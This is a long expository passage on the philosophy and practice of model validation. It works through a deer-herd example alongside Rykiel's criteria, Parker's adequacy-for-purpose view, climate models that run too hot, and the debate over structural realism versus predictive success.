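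Rykiel responds to the argument that natural systems are always open by saying that validation takes place within a closed system of stated assumptions. He concedes that the context may change or may never have been what the modeller assumed. His response keeps the verdict logically sound, but the user has to decide whether the real island still matches the assumptions and bears the risk of being wrong.

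### The 75 per cent rule on twenty deer counts

Ecologists had no agreed standard for this, so Rykiel proposed that, in a model of change over time, the output for the most important variables should fall within the 95 per cent confidence interval 75 per cent of the time. He offered this as a first suggestion, to be refined according to the model's purpose and the accuracy the problem requires.

Suppose the rangers have estimated the herd's size in each of 20 years, with a confidence interval for each estimate. The three-quarters threshold is then 15 years, so the model passes if its figure falls inside the interval in 16 years (80 per cent) but fails if it does so in only 14 (70 per cent).

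Twenty years is a short record for separating such similar scores. If the years are independent, a model that lands inside the interval 70 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 42 per cent chance of passing, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time has about a 20 per cent chance of failing. Both of Balci's risks, accepting a bad model and rejecting a good one, are large here.

A worse problem is that poor data make the test easier to pass. Suppose the model is 60 deer too high every year. If the rangers' estimates have a standard error of 20 deer, each interval extends about 39 deer on either side of the estimate, and the model will fall inside in about 3 of the 20 years. If the agency spends less on the survey and the standard error rises to 60, the intervals extend about 118 deer each way, the same model falls inside in about 17 years, and it has roughly a nine in ten chance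 of passing. The rule tolerates a constant error of about 1.3 standard errors, which is 26 deer with the careful survey and 77 with the cheaper one. Neither figure depends on how large an error the herd could survive.

Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, found the same fault in ordinary statistical tests of models. These tests assume that the model agrees with reality unless the data show a clear difference, so a test with little power to detect differences is more likely to validate the model. Robinson and Froese proposed starting instead from the hypothesis that the model is unacceptable, and they demonstrated the method on a model of forest growth.

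The agency could do this by first deciding that an average error of up to 50 deer is tolerable. It would then accept the model only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the average error over the 20 years lay between −50 and 50. A model that is 40 deer too high would typically give an interval from 33 to 47 with the careful survey, and pass. With the cheap survey, the interval would run from about 18 to 62, and the model would fail until the agency collected better data. The model that is 60 deer too high would usually fail with either survey. Under this test, poor measurement no longer makes a model more likely to pass, but the agency has to justify the limit of 50 deer.

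### Who decides what is good enough

In the notes to their article, Oreskes and colleagues raise the main objection to validity by stated criteria. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment* by Davis, Olague and Goodrich (1991), had proposed that a model of a waste repository need only be adequate for a given purpose, in this case assessing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate.

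Davis and colleagues acknowledged that defining "adequate" would ultimately be a subjective decision by the regulator, who should consider whether the tests were relevant, how many there were, how well the model did on them and how well it matched what was known about the site. After a test, they would call a model only "invalid" or "not invalid", never valid, much as a jury can find a defendant not guilty without finding them innocent. None of the tests could show that the regulation itself protected anyone.

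The later history of Yucca Mountain shows that this was a practical worry. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency required the repository to meet its radiation limits for 10,000 years. According to Physics Today's *Court rules against 10 000-year radiation safety standard at Yucca Mountain*, the agency chose that period on "policy considerations", although the National Academy of Sciences had advised measuring safety at the time of greatest risk and had warned that some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year period because the law required the standards to follow the Academy's findings. The agency's revised rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), keeps a limit of 150 microsieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and adds a limit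 of 1 millisievert a year from then until a million years after disposal. A model could have been adequate for showing compliance with the 2001 rule but useless for judging the site's safety at the time of greatest risk.

Rykiel's scheme can express this difference, since "to show compliance with the 2001 rule" and "to show that the site is safe" are separate purposes, but it does not show which one to choose.

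A second note is about who decides what is acceptable. When the data are too uncertain for a model ever to meet its performance criterion, Tsang suggests changing the criterion to something more plausible that is still acceptable for the problem. In heavily fractured rock, for example, it is probably impossible to predict the concentration of a tracer, a substance hydrologists use to follow the water, at one point and one moment, so the criterion might become the total over a region and a period. That may be enough for a safety assessment if the danger depends on the total amount released, but it would not be enough for a farmer whose well is at one of the points.

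Philosophers have discussed such choices in debates about the place of values in science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, develop his example of a batch of belt buckles. A few faulty buckles matter much more if they hold people in their seats during a car crash than if they hold up trousers. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that a scientist's single verdict cannot serve every user, because a doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child needs a different degree of assurance from a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. Lusk and Elliott propose writing the use into the hypothesis, which is close to what Rykiel had asked of modellers.

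Some philosophers think scientists should not make these judgements. Gregor Betz holds that scientists should assess only what is true, for the sake of democratic institutions and personal autonomy. On this view, the deer modeller would report an average error of 60 animals and let the agency decide whether that was tolerable. This division of work is sensible but incomplete, because value judgements also enter through choices that look technical. The philosopher Heather Douglas discusses animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A researcher who sets a stricter level of statistical significance will miss more real harms, which may lead to too little regulation. A looser level will produce more false alarms and unnecessary costs for industry. Setting the 95 and the 75 in Rykiel's rule involves the same kind of choice.

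Lusk and Elliott describe how Haasnoot and colleagues worked with stakeholders to set the conditions of adequacy for a model built to help the Dutch government compare ways of adapting the Rhine delta to climate change. The model had to be fast enough to run many times and accurate enough to rank the options. The team accepted errors too small to affect the decision. This gives a reason for the tolerance, which Rykiel's general rule does not, but the tolerance still depends on which stakeholders took part.

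### Can a convention settle it?

Rykiel agreed that no purely objective criterion exists. He argued that scientists should adopt a convention, like the 5 per cent level of statistical significance, which is arbitrary but familiar. Until then, he thought modellers should state their criteria and let users judge whether these were good enough. He also advised modellers to give general audiences measures of performance and acceptability rather than simply declare a model valid.

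People who model rivers did adopt numerical standards. *Model evaluation guidelines for systematic quantification of accuracy in watershed simulations* bases its ratings on a review of earlier work. A simulation is satisfactory if it passes three tests, two of which use these measures:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measurements from their mean)

RSR = (root mean square error) / (standard deviation of the measurements)

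The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, must be above 0.50, and RSR must be no more than 0.70. These two requirements are nearly the same because RSR is the square root of 1 − NSE. An RSR of 0.70 corresponds to an NSE of 0.51. The remaining test limits average bias to 25 per cent for streamflow, 55 per cent for sediment, and 70 per cent for nitrogen and phosphorus.

Shared thresholds let a reader compare one river model with another and make it harder for modellers to call whatever result they get acceptable. But if a river carries 100 tonnes of nitrogen a year, a model could estimate anywhere from 30 to 170 tonnes and still pass the bias test. That may be accurate enough to find the most polluted stretch of the river, but far too imprecise to decide whether a town has exceeded a legal limit of 120 tonnes. Oreskes and colleagues had recommended words such as "good" and "fair" because they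 prompt people to ask what the words mean in a given context, a question that a fixed number can discourage.

Other fields have not set a numerical threshold. *Validation, Verification, and Calibration*, Mazzotti and Vinci's guide for people restoring the Florida Everglades, adopts Rykiel's definitions but describes conventions and standards as the next step. Drug regulators have agreed on a procedure instead of a number. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) is the European version of an international guideline on using models as evidence about medicines. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*, the framework covers the question to be answered, the model's context of use, its influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. This is closer to Rykiel's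 three requirements than to his 75 per cent rule, and it directly addresses Rudner's point about the seriousness of mistakes.

Rykiel's answer therefore meets the objection that validation must be a claim to truth, because a modeller who states the purpose, criteria and context has made a specific claim that others can check and challenge. It does less to settle who should judge whether the model is valid. Leaving that judgement to the user works for a wildlife agency that sets the tolerance, reads the forecasts and loses the herd if its judgement is wrong. At Yucca Mountain the user is a regulator, and the people who might drink the water, most of whom have not been born, had no part in choosing the criteria.

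## What makes a model adequate for a purpose

Rykiel told modellers to state a purpose, criteria and a context, but he said little about what makes a model adequate for a purpose. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker took up that question in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She is one of the critics who would rather test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose than try to confirm the model itself.

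In her account, a purpose is a goal, usually to find something out. This is true even in practical projects such as the Rhine delta model, which is meant to help protect the Netherlands from floods and keep it supplied with fresh water. The model's immediate purpose is to predict roughly what each water policy would lead to. Some goals need clarifying before anyone can test a model against them. For example, scientists who disagree about what an explanation is will also disagree about whether a model explains how a drug acts on the brain.

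### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Parker gives two definitions, which apply to any tool and not just to models. One is about a single instance of use:

A tool M is adequate for purpose P in instance I if and only if someone achieves P by using M in I.

The other is about a type of use, or context of use:

A tool is adequate for a purpose in a given context if and only if people who use it in contexts of that type are very likely to achieve that purpose.

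Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. Adequacy in a single instance is a weak requirement, because a coin toss that happened to give the right answer would also meet it.

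The second definition excludes the coin, which would be wrong half the time. Parker illustrates this definition with a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level along a coast when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the surge at certain places will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The context includes these forecasters, their method of producing a forecast, and their usual circumstances, such as having power for their computers and a climate like today's. The model is adequate in this context if their predictions are very likely to be right. Parker thinks a model could hardly meet this standard by luck, unless someone defined the context so narrowly that it covered only a few cases.

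Adequacy is all or nothing, but many goals can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent. Parker therefore defines fitness as a matter of degree. The evaluator ranks the possible levels of achievement from barely acceptable to most desirable, and a model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher level.

The ranking of two models can depend on what "very likely" means. Suppose model A predicts the height of the surge to within a metre in 99 storms out of 100 and to within half a metre in 85, while model B does so in 92 and 91 storms respectively. If "very likely" means at least 90 per cent of the time, B is fitter, because only B is adequate for the half-metre goal. If it means at least 95 per cent, A is fitter, because A is adequate for the one-metre goal and B is adequate for neither. Parker lets the required likelihood vary with the importance of the goal, but her definitions leave open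 Rudner's question of how sure one must be when mistakes are serious.

### The five parts of the problem

Philosophers who write about models have mostly asked how a model relates to its target system. Parker argues that, to be adequate for a purpose, a model must suit five things together: the target, the user, the method, the background circumstances and the goal. She calls these the dimensions of a "problem space", and an adequate model is a solution to the problem they define.

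A model can represent its target well and still be inadequate for its purpose. A delicate physical model may be useless for teaching in a building that vibrates. Very accurate equations may be too complex for people to find the explanation they want. The team that built the Rhine delta model praised it for being transparent, easy to adapt and fast, because they wanted to explore policies with the people affected.

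The method can even determine which inaccuracies do harm. Parker mentions a predictive model whose idealization, or deliberate simplification, amplifies common errors in the starting data instead of compensating for them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose surge forecasters overestimate the wind, which by itself makes the predicted surge 20 per cent too high. A "low" model contains a simplification that reduces every predicted surge by 15 per cent, and a "high" model contains one that increases it by 15 per cent. The dangerous level is 3.5 metres.

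| Model and wind data | Prediction when the real surge is 3 m | Prediction when the real surge is 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Low model, wind overestimated | 3.06 m | 4.08 m |
| High model, wind overestimated | 4.14 m | 5.52 m |
| Low model, wind accurate | 2.55 m | 3.40 m |
| High model, wind accurate | 3.45 m | 4.60 m |

When the forecasters overestimate the wind, the low model is right about both storms and the high model gives a false alarm. If they buy better instruments, the low model misses the dangerous storm and the high model is right about both. Which model is adequate therefore depends on how the forecasters estimate the wind.

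### Cancelling errors and the right reasons

The low model predicts well because two errors cancel. Under Parker's definitions, a model may be adequate either because all its errors are small or because large ones systematically compensate for each other. Weather forecasters do something similar on purpose when they correct a model's output for known biases.

Relying on errors that cancel is acceptable only as long as they keep cancelling. Mitchell's 1970 climate projection left out methane and made an error about the oceans, but these errors offset each other, so the projection was adequate in that instance for estimating the rate of warming. It would have projected warming poorly if countries had cut methane emissions sharply and let carbon dioxide rise, because leaving out methane would have offset less of the error about the oceans.

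Sometimes the purpose rules out a model that is right only because its errors cancel. Parker notes that the goal may be to predict an event correctly for roughly the right reasons, which means accounting for the main factors that determine the outcome. Because a scientist who needs the right causes can write this requirement into the purpose, her view includes much of what people want when they ask for a realistic model, without imposing the requirement on a forecaster who needs only a warning.

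The words "roughly" and "main factors" still need interpreting. The low model includes the wind, but it starts with a wind that is too strong and then weakens the wind's effect. It passes if the right reasons require only the right list of causes, but fails if each cause must also have about the right strength. The stricter reading is the useful one for a forecaster who wants to know whether the model will still work after a change of instruments.

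The two kinds of success also leave different evidence. If the forecasts are right because all the errors are small, the winds fed into the model should match measurements at sea, and a poor match is evidence against the model. If they are right because errors cancel, a poor match is expected. Parker observes that without a hypothesis about how a model succeeds, an evaluator often cannot tell how well its intermediate results should fit the data.

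### Collecting evidence of adequacy

The most convincing test is to use the model in a sample of the cases that matter and see how often the user succeeds. The strength of the evidence depends on how many cases there are and how hard they are. If the surge forecasts are right for 20 storms out of 20, the long-run success rate could still be as low as 86 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would take 59 correct forecasts in a row to rule out a rate below 95 per cent. Even 59 correct forecasts would be little evidence if most of the storms were weak, because a forecaster who always said "no danger" would have been right about those storms too.

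Often nobody can run such a test. Scientists do not want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether their model predicts where the radioactive material will go. At most one of several scenarios for future emissions will happen, so predictions for the others cannot be compared with real outcomes. Evaluators have to rely on other cases, such as the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, good results give only weak support for using the model at the reactor.

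How a modeller built a model can also be evidence of whether it is adequate. A climate model whose ocean has no internal currents is plainly inadequate for studying how those currents will change. A mouse species is a more promising model for testing a drug if it shares certain biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the local laboratory. Engineers sometimes test a model's components separately, and might require one result to be within 5 per cent of the measurements. But here too, a large error in one component is not evidence against the whole model if the engineers expect another component to offset it.

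Adequacy is therefore harder to assess than accuracy. An evaluator can check a model's accuracy one feature at a time and combine the results, but judging its adequacy may require considering several parts of the model together, along with the method for using it.

Evaluators also have to combine these kinds of evidence into a verdict, and Parker admits they seldom explain how. The Rhine delta team checked whether their model correctly showed when past lake levels had crossed the thresholds for serious damage. They also asked experts and stakeholders whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. After answering yes to a series of such questions, they declared the model fit for its purpose, without saying why those answers were enough. Many modellers do less. Nicolaidis Lindqvist, Collste and colleagues found broad agreement that simulation models must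 be fit for purpose, but also found that individual studies rarely define fitness for purpose clearly in advance and then assess it.

### Objections and Parker's replies

The philosopher Joel Katzav worried that adequacy for purpose is too demanding a standard to be useful for climate models, since scientists often cannot show that a model will predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. He proposed asking only whether a model's results are real possibilities, which roughly means that there is no good reason to think they could not happen. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that it is easier to show a model is adequate for it. Where evaluators cannot show that a model is adequate for any purpose they care about, she blames the state of the evidence, not her account. The reply works, but a government choosing the height of a sea wall still needs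 more than a list of possibilities.

She gives a similar answer to the complaint that scientists sometimes just want an accurate description of the world, which is that accurate description can be a purpose too. Her view rules out grading a model without saying what the grade is for, which answers a critic who says the view excludes nothing if every standard can be rewritten as a purpose. It also allows scientists to study a model's accuracy first and decide later what they can use it for.

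Another objection is that Parker's definitions blame models for the failures of their users or methods. If a user is too confused to understand an excellent model, the model counts as inadequate. She answers that it is inadequate only in that context, and that the best remedy may be to train the user or improve the method. Scientists who have to work with an imperfect method also need to know whether the model will serve their purpose with that method.

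The last worry is that accuracy no longer seems special, since a model's speed or ease of use also counts. Parker agrees that very accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but denies that they are always the best tool. She thinks faster computers won't change that, because people's understanding will still be limited. The Rhine delta team had a five-year programme in which to compare their options, so a model that took six years to run would have been no use to them, however accurately it represented the river.

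### Climate models that ran too hot

Climate scientists had to make this kind of judgement about CMIP6, a collection of models that research groups around the world had run for an international comparison project. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest post by climate researchers, reports that 18 per cent of these models had an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5°C, meaning that the planet eventually warms by more than 5°C if carbon dioxide doubles. A 2020 review of several kinds of evidence had put the very likely range at 2.2 to 4.9°C. The very sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average CMIP6 model warmed about 25 per cent faster than the real world over 55 years.

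The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, had normally given every model equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". For its sixth report, it instead used studies that gave more weight to models that better matched past warming, and combined their results with those of a simpler model tuned to the best estimates of climate sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C cooler than the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario.

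*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes how scientists downweighted or excluded some "hot" climate models, which warm too fast, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. It treats this as an example of judging adequacy for purpose. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, also suggests that the new ways of weighting models fit this approach. Carbon Brief argues for keeping the hot models because some projections, such as those of drought in south-west North America, vary a great deal between models for reasons that have little to do with climate sensitivity, which is how strongly a model warms as carbon dioxide rises. A model that warms too fast may therefore be no worse than the others on drought, and leaving it out would lose information.

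They also describe a method that makes the hot models useful again. A researcher can ask what each model projects for when the world has warmed by 2°C, whatever the year, instead of what it projects for 2100. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its projection for that point may still be reasonable. This approach changes the method and the question but not the model or the target. The method does not tell a government when the world will reach 2°C, and it can mislead where the effects depend on how fast the warming happened.

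Although scientists excluded the hot models from their final estimate of warming, those models were adequate for helping to establish the pattern used to produce it. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) explains that the whole collection of models showed a consistent relationship between past and future warming. Scientists then used the models that followed this pattern and also matched past observations, which lowered the top of the models' range for one measure of future warming by nearly 1°C.

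The case is strong evidence against giving each model one overall grade. It is weaker evidence against judging models by accuracy, because someone who checked accuracy one variable at a time could also have rejected a model's temperature results and kept its drought results. But that person could not easily explain why the change of method made a model useful without making it more accurate.

### When the people who make data do not use them

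In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) later extended the view from simulation models to data, including data models, which are the products of processing data, such as a corrected set of measurements or a graph. A rain gauge might record 35 millimetres when wind has blown some of the rain past it, and a correction for wind might raise the figure to 41. The uncorrected figure is too low, but it is good enough to show that more than 10 millimetres fell. Bokulich and Parker also call data "adequate given resources" if the user has the information, skills and equipment to achieve the purpose with them in some coherent way.

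Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test of data when one group generates the data and another uses them. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, where researchers use software to identify the microbes in a sample from its DNA. She also proposes distinguishing three meanings of "data model".

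When different people produce and use a data set, the producers cannot test it against purposes they have never heard of, and the users may not know which choices the producers made. The second problem is severe in microbiome research. *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (a data set from 2024) started as an attempt to document how software tools differ in what they count as evidence that a microbe is present, a choice with no single correct answer. The researchers had to give up because published papers described their methods too inconsistently. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse*, by Kelliher, Ettinger and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 700 microbiome researchers, many of whom had difficulty reusing data because of problems with processing and with metadata, the records that describe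 how a data set came about.

Data collected for one purpose can sometimes be adequate for another. Bokulich and Parker describe how scientists used data from the motion sensors that kept the Mars rover Curiosity upright to measure gravity on a mountain. The scientists concluded that the rock below was not dense enough to have once lain under kilometres of sediment. They could use the data this way because they knew enough about the sensors to recalibrate them and correct for other influences. Bokulich and Parker therefore want data sets to include a record of their original purpose and of every later change.

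This remedy works only if somebody has kept the record, and microbiome researchers often have not. Parker could still say that a poorly documented data set is or is not adequate for a given use, whether or not anyone can tell. That protects her definition, but Wallis's complaint is about evaluation, and a standard is of little help if neither the producer nor the user can apply it. Wallis therefore identifies a serious limit on the test's use. This is not a reason to go back to judging data by accuracy alone, because a user who does not know how the software identified the microbes cannot judge the accuracy of the identifications either.

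The same difficulty can arise with simulation models. The IPCC published its corrected projections only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers who studied local rainfall or heatwaves had to use the original CMIP6 output. A Carbon Brief article warned that many of these researchers did not know about the hot models and were still giving every model equal weight in their averages. Without that knowledge, they could not judge whether the models suited their purpose. The missing information was easy to supply, and the article listed each model's sensitivity.

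## When the structure of a model has to be right

The equation for the island's deer combines births and deaths in a single term for natural growth, so it cannot show whether crowding lowers the birth rate or raises the death rate. An agency that only sets hunting quotas may never need to know which, but a biologist studying what limits the herd does, as does an agency that plans to control the herd by means other than hunting.

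### Two deer models with the same population curve

Suppose two modellers each split the growth term into births and deaths. N is still the number of deer, and for now nobody hunts.

| | Births per deer per year | Deaths per deer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 − 0.0004N | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.0004N |

Crowding lowers the birth rate in Model A and raises the death rate in Model B. In both, births minus deaths come to 0.4 − 0.0004N per deer, which is the original equation with r at 0.4 and K at 1,000. A herd of 200 therefore grows to 264 and then 342 in either model, and eventually levels off at 1,000. We can't distinguish the models by counting the herd, just as we couldn't distinguish the two aquifers by measuring well levels.

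The two models also give the same predictions about hunting. If hunters kill an extra tenth of the herd each year, growth per deer falls to 0.3 − 0.0004N and the herd settles at 750. The largest fixed quota that the herd can replace is 100 deer a year.

Now suppose the agency bans hunting and uses contraceptive darts that leave half the does infertile, which halves the birth rate at any herd size. Model A predicts that the herd will settle at 750 deer, and Model B predicts 375. In Model A, crowding eases as the herd shrinks, so the fertile does bear more fawns and make up much of the loss. In Model B, births stay at 0.25 per deer, so the herd shrinks until the death rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The difference would show quickly, since Model A predicts 950 deer after one year of darting and Model B predicts 750.

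The rangers can find out which model is wrong without firing a dart. When the herd is steady at 1,000, Model A implies 100 births a year and Model B implies 500, so even a rough count of fawns would distinguish them.

### What "the right structure" can mean

People who ask for the right structure may be thinking of a model's equations, its causal mechanism or its response to an intervention.

Equations are easy to compare, but comparing them isn't enough to tell whether two models share a cause. Models A and B have different equations for births and deaths, yet these combine into the same equation for the herd. That equation also fits yeast growing in a flask, which doesn't mean that yeast and deer stop multiplying for the same reason. Two models can also share a cause without having matching equations. A program that follows each deer separately, with no equation for the whole herd, could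 still make crowded females less fertile, as Model A does.

For a modeller, structural realism is the requirement that a model's causal mechanism, meaning its parts and the ways they affect one another, correspond to that of the target system. If crowding on the island makes female deer less fertile, Model A meets this requirement on that point and Model B does not. But Model A doesn't specify whether crowding does this through hunger or disease. An agency planning to feed the deer in winter would need that detail.

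A claim about interventions has to specify the intervention, because Models A and B make the same predictions about extra deaths but different ones about the darts. Even "reducing births" is too vague, since both models would predict a herd of 875 if the agency removed one newborn fawn a year for every 20 deer on the island.

People can also learn the effect of an intervention without knowing the mechanism. The agency could pick ten islands at random out of twenty similar ones, use the darts there and compare the herds with those on the other ten. Statisticians call this a black-box method. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), argues that associating the word "causal" with such methods leads to many problems. One example is spillover, where treating one group also affects another. If deer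 wandered between a darted valley and an untreated one, the treatment would change both herds and spoil the comparison. The traditional black-box approach treats spillover as an annoyance that violates its assumptions, but a model of the deer's movements could represent it.

### Why the relations need names

A claim about structure conveys very little unless it specifies the relations involved. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) made this objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that the structure of the unperceived world is all people can know about it.

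Newman began by defining two systems as having the same structure if you can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first system are related exactly when their partners in the second are. His example was a random group of people, some of whom know each other. If you draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people.

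By this definition, it is very easy for two things to share a structure. If a collection has enough objects, then for any pattern you choose, some relation among those objects has it. So someone who claims only that the world contains a relation with a certain structure has said almost nothing beyond how many objects there are.

We can draw each deer model as three dots, for herd size, birth rate and death rate, with an arrow wherever one affects another. In both drawings, arrows run from the birth rate and the death rate to herd size. Model A also has an arrow from herd size to the birth rate, while Model B has one from herd size to the death rate. Without the labels, the two drawings are identical, so a modeller who claimed only that a model had "the same structure" as the island would be right about both or wrong about both. A count of fawns can test the claim only after the modeller has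 said what the dots and arrows stand for.

Newman considered the reply that only real relations should count, not ones invented by listing pairs. He imagined four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the others and links no other pair. Someone could define this relation by listing the pairs, but it is also the relation of having names from different alphabets, which is trivial but real. He saw no way to rule out trivial relations if people knew only which objects a relation linked. Russell would therefore have to admit that people directly understand at least one relation, such as one event being causally next to another.

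Modellers are in a better position than Russell was, because they know what a birth is and can count fawns. The objection therefore doesn't weaken a claim that crowding lowers births on this island, but it does undermine vague praise that a model "captures the structure" of a system.

### A philosophical thesis with the same name

In philosophy, "structural realism" usually means a thesis about how far to believe scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, John Worrall introduced it into modern debate in 1989 to break a stalemate between two arguments. Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Their opponents reply that scientists have abandoned many successful theories and will probably abandon current ones too.

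Worrall answered that the structure of a successful theory often survives when the rest of it is abandoned. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel explained light as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, that filled all space. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later described light as a wave in the electromagnetic field, and physicists gave up the ether. But Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects also follow from Maxwell's theory.

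Worrall's view is almost the reverse of what modellers demand. He counts Fresnel's theory as real knowledge of the world because its equations were right, even though its mechanism was wrong. A modeller who insists on the right mechanism would have to reject the theory. Somebody could therefore accept Worrall's account of physics and still reject a deer model for having the wrong cause. Philosophers have also used Newman's objection against Worrall's thesis, which is more exposed to it because it concerns unobservable things.

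### Right behaviour for the right reasons

Barlas (1994) stated in *Model Validation in System Dynamics* that in system dynamics, the method Forrester founded, a model's validity means the validity of its internal structure, not its output. A critic can refute a model by showing that one equation conflicts with a known causal relationship, even if the model's behaviour matches the real system's. If the rangers already know that deer die at the same rate in crowded and sparse years, they can reject Model B without running it.

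Barlas put the tests in a fixed order. The modeller first compares each equation with what people know about the system, checks the units and tries extreme values. The modeller then runs simulations under conditions that might expose a faulty structure. Only after these tests, the modeller checks how well the model reproduces patterns in past behaviour, such as trends and cycles, rather than exact values. If the model fails a structural test, the modeller must change its structure and may not adjust parameters just to make it pass.

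The extreme-value test can show where an equation breaks down, but not which cause is real. In the deer example, Model A's birth rate reaches zero at 1,250 deer and is negative above that. Model B's death rate exceeds 1 above 2,250 deer, so more deer die than exist. The test therefore catches Model A at a smaller herd size, even if crowding really does lower births. Setting births to zero above 1,250 deer repairs Model A, and the two models then predict different populations for herds above that size. From a herd of 1,500, Model A predicts 1,350 the next year and Model B predicts 1,200.

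Another test, which Barlas calls modified-behaviour prediction, bears directly on the cause. The modeller finds data on an altered version of the real system and changes the model in the same way. If another agency had already used the darts on a similar island, its records could show which model was wrong.

The same article defines validation as establishing confidence in a model's usefulness for its purpose, and presents models as more or less useful rather than true or false. This is consistent with demanding the right structure, because people who use system dynamics want to redesign a company or a policy and need to know what will happen when they change something. Barlas returned to the subject in *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996). According to Pala and colleagues, that article holds that the internal structure has to represent the aspects of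 the problem that are relevant to the objectives. On this reading, the demand for the right structure follows from a purpose, and a forecaster with a different purpose need not accept it.

Putting structure first also assumes that people already know the causes. If nobody knows what limits the herd, the modeller has little to compare the equations with and has to infer the structure from how the herd behaves. The ecologists Volker Grimm and Steven Railsback developed pattern-oriented modelling for such cases. They also want a structurally realistic model, but they use observed behaviour to find the structure before it is settled.

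### Friedman's defence of false assumptions

In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, with no separate test of whether its assumptions are realistic. He held that a valuable theory explains a lot with a little, so it must leave out most of what is going on, and its assumptions will be false as descriptions. His best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player works out complicated equations before each one, though no player does.

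In 1971, Van Horn took a similar view of simulation. As Pala and colleagues report, he thought modellers should validate a specific set of insights and not necessarily the mechanism that generated them.

Ecologists have a version of this argument about neutral models, which assume that individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing and dying. *The Neutral—Niche Debate* contrasts instrumentalists, who care about prediction and other uses, with realists, who give more weight to a model's content and assumptions. Realism has been more popular in ecology. Ecologists tend to prefer small, detailed models and usually dismiss general ones as too simplistic, even when their predictions are correct.

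The deer example does not refute Friedman. If the agency only wants to predict the herd under hunting, either model will work. If it also wants to predict the effect of the darts, at least one model will predict badly, and Friedman would reject it for that. But the agency has to choose a model before it fires any darts, when its only evidence is a series of herd counts that both models match.

Counting fawns would help, but the birth rate is an assumption of each model, and Friedman's rule discourages testing assumptions. He did allow that evidence about an assumption can count indirectly if the assumption is also one of the theory's implications. This lets him accept the fawn count, but it removes most of the difference between testing predictions and testing assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared following the strict form of Friedman's rule to buying a used car after a road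 test without looking under the hood. The engine's condition is useful evidence of how the car will run on roads the buyer has not tried.

In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) are more permissive than Friedman. They argue that a theory can help people understand or manage the world even if most of its observable predictions are wrong. Insisting on general accuracy is like buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread, when a bread knife is cheaper and cuts better. A model that put the herd at 2,000 instead of 1,000 might still correctly predict that the darts would reduce it by a quarter, and that prediction could be all the agency needed to choose between darts and hunting.

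They do describe someone for whom general accuracy would be worthwhile, a person who wants to predict all sorts of facts without thinking about which theory to use. An agency that cannot foresee what its next director will propose is partly in this position. It has a reason to pay for a more realistic model than its present plans require, though perhaps not for one that is right about everything.

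### Whether a model is a hypothesis

Suppose the agency has used Model B to set quotas for 20 years, and every forecast has been within the 10 per cent limit. Then a student counts the fawns and finds about 100. Rykiel explains that Caswell, in his 1976 article, used "validated" and "invalidated" for the engineering question of whether a model predicts well enough, and "corroborated" and "refuted" for the scientific question of whether its theory survives testing. In these terms, Model B is validated as a predictive tool, but its theory is refuted. The agency can keep using it to set quotas, but nobody should cite its 20 years of accurate forecasts as evidence that crowding kills deer.

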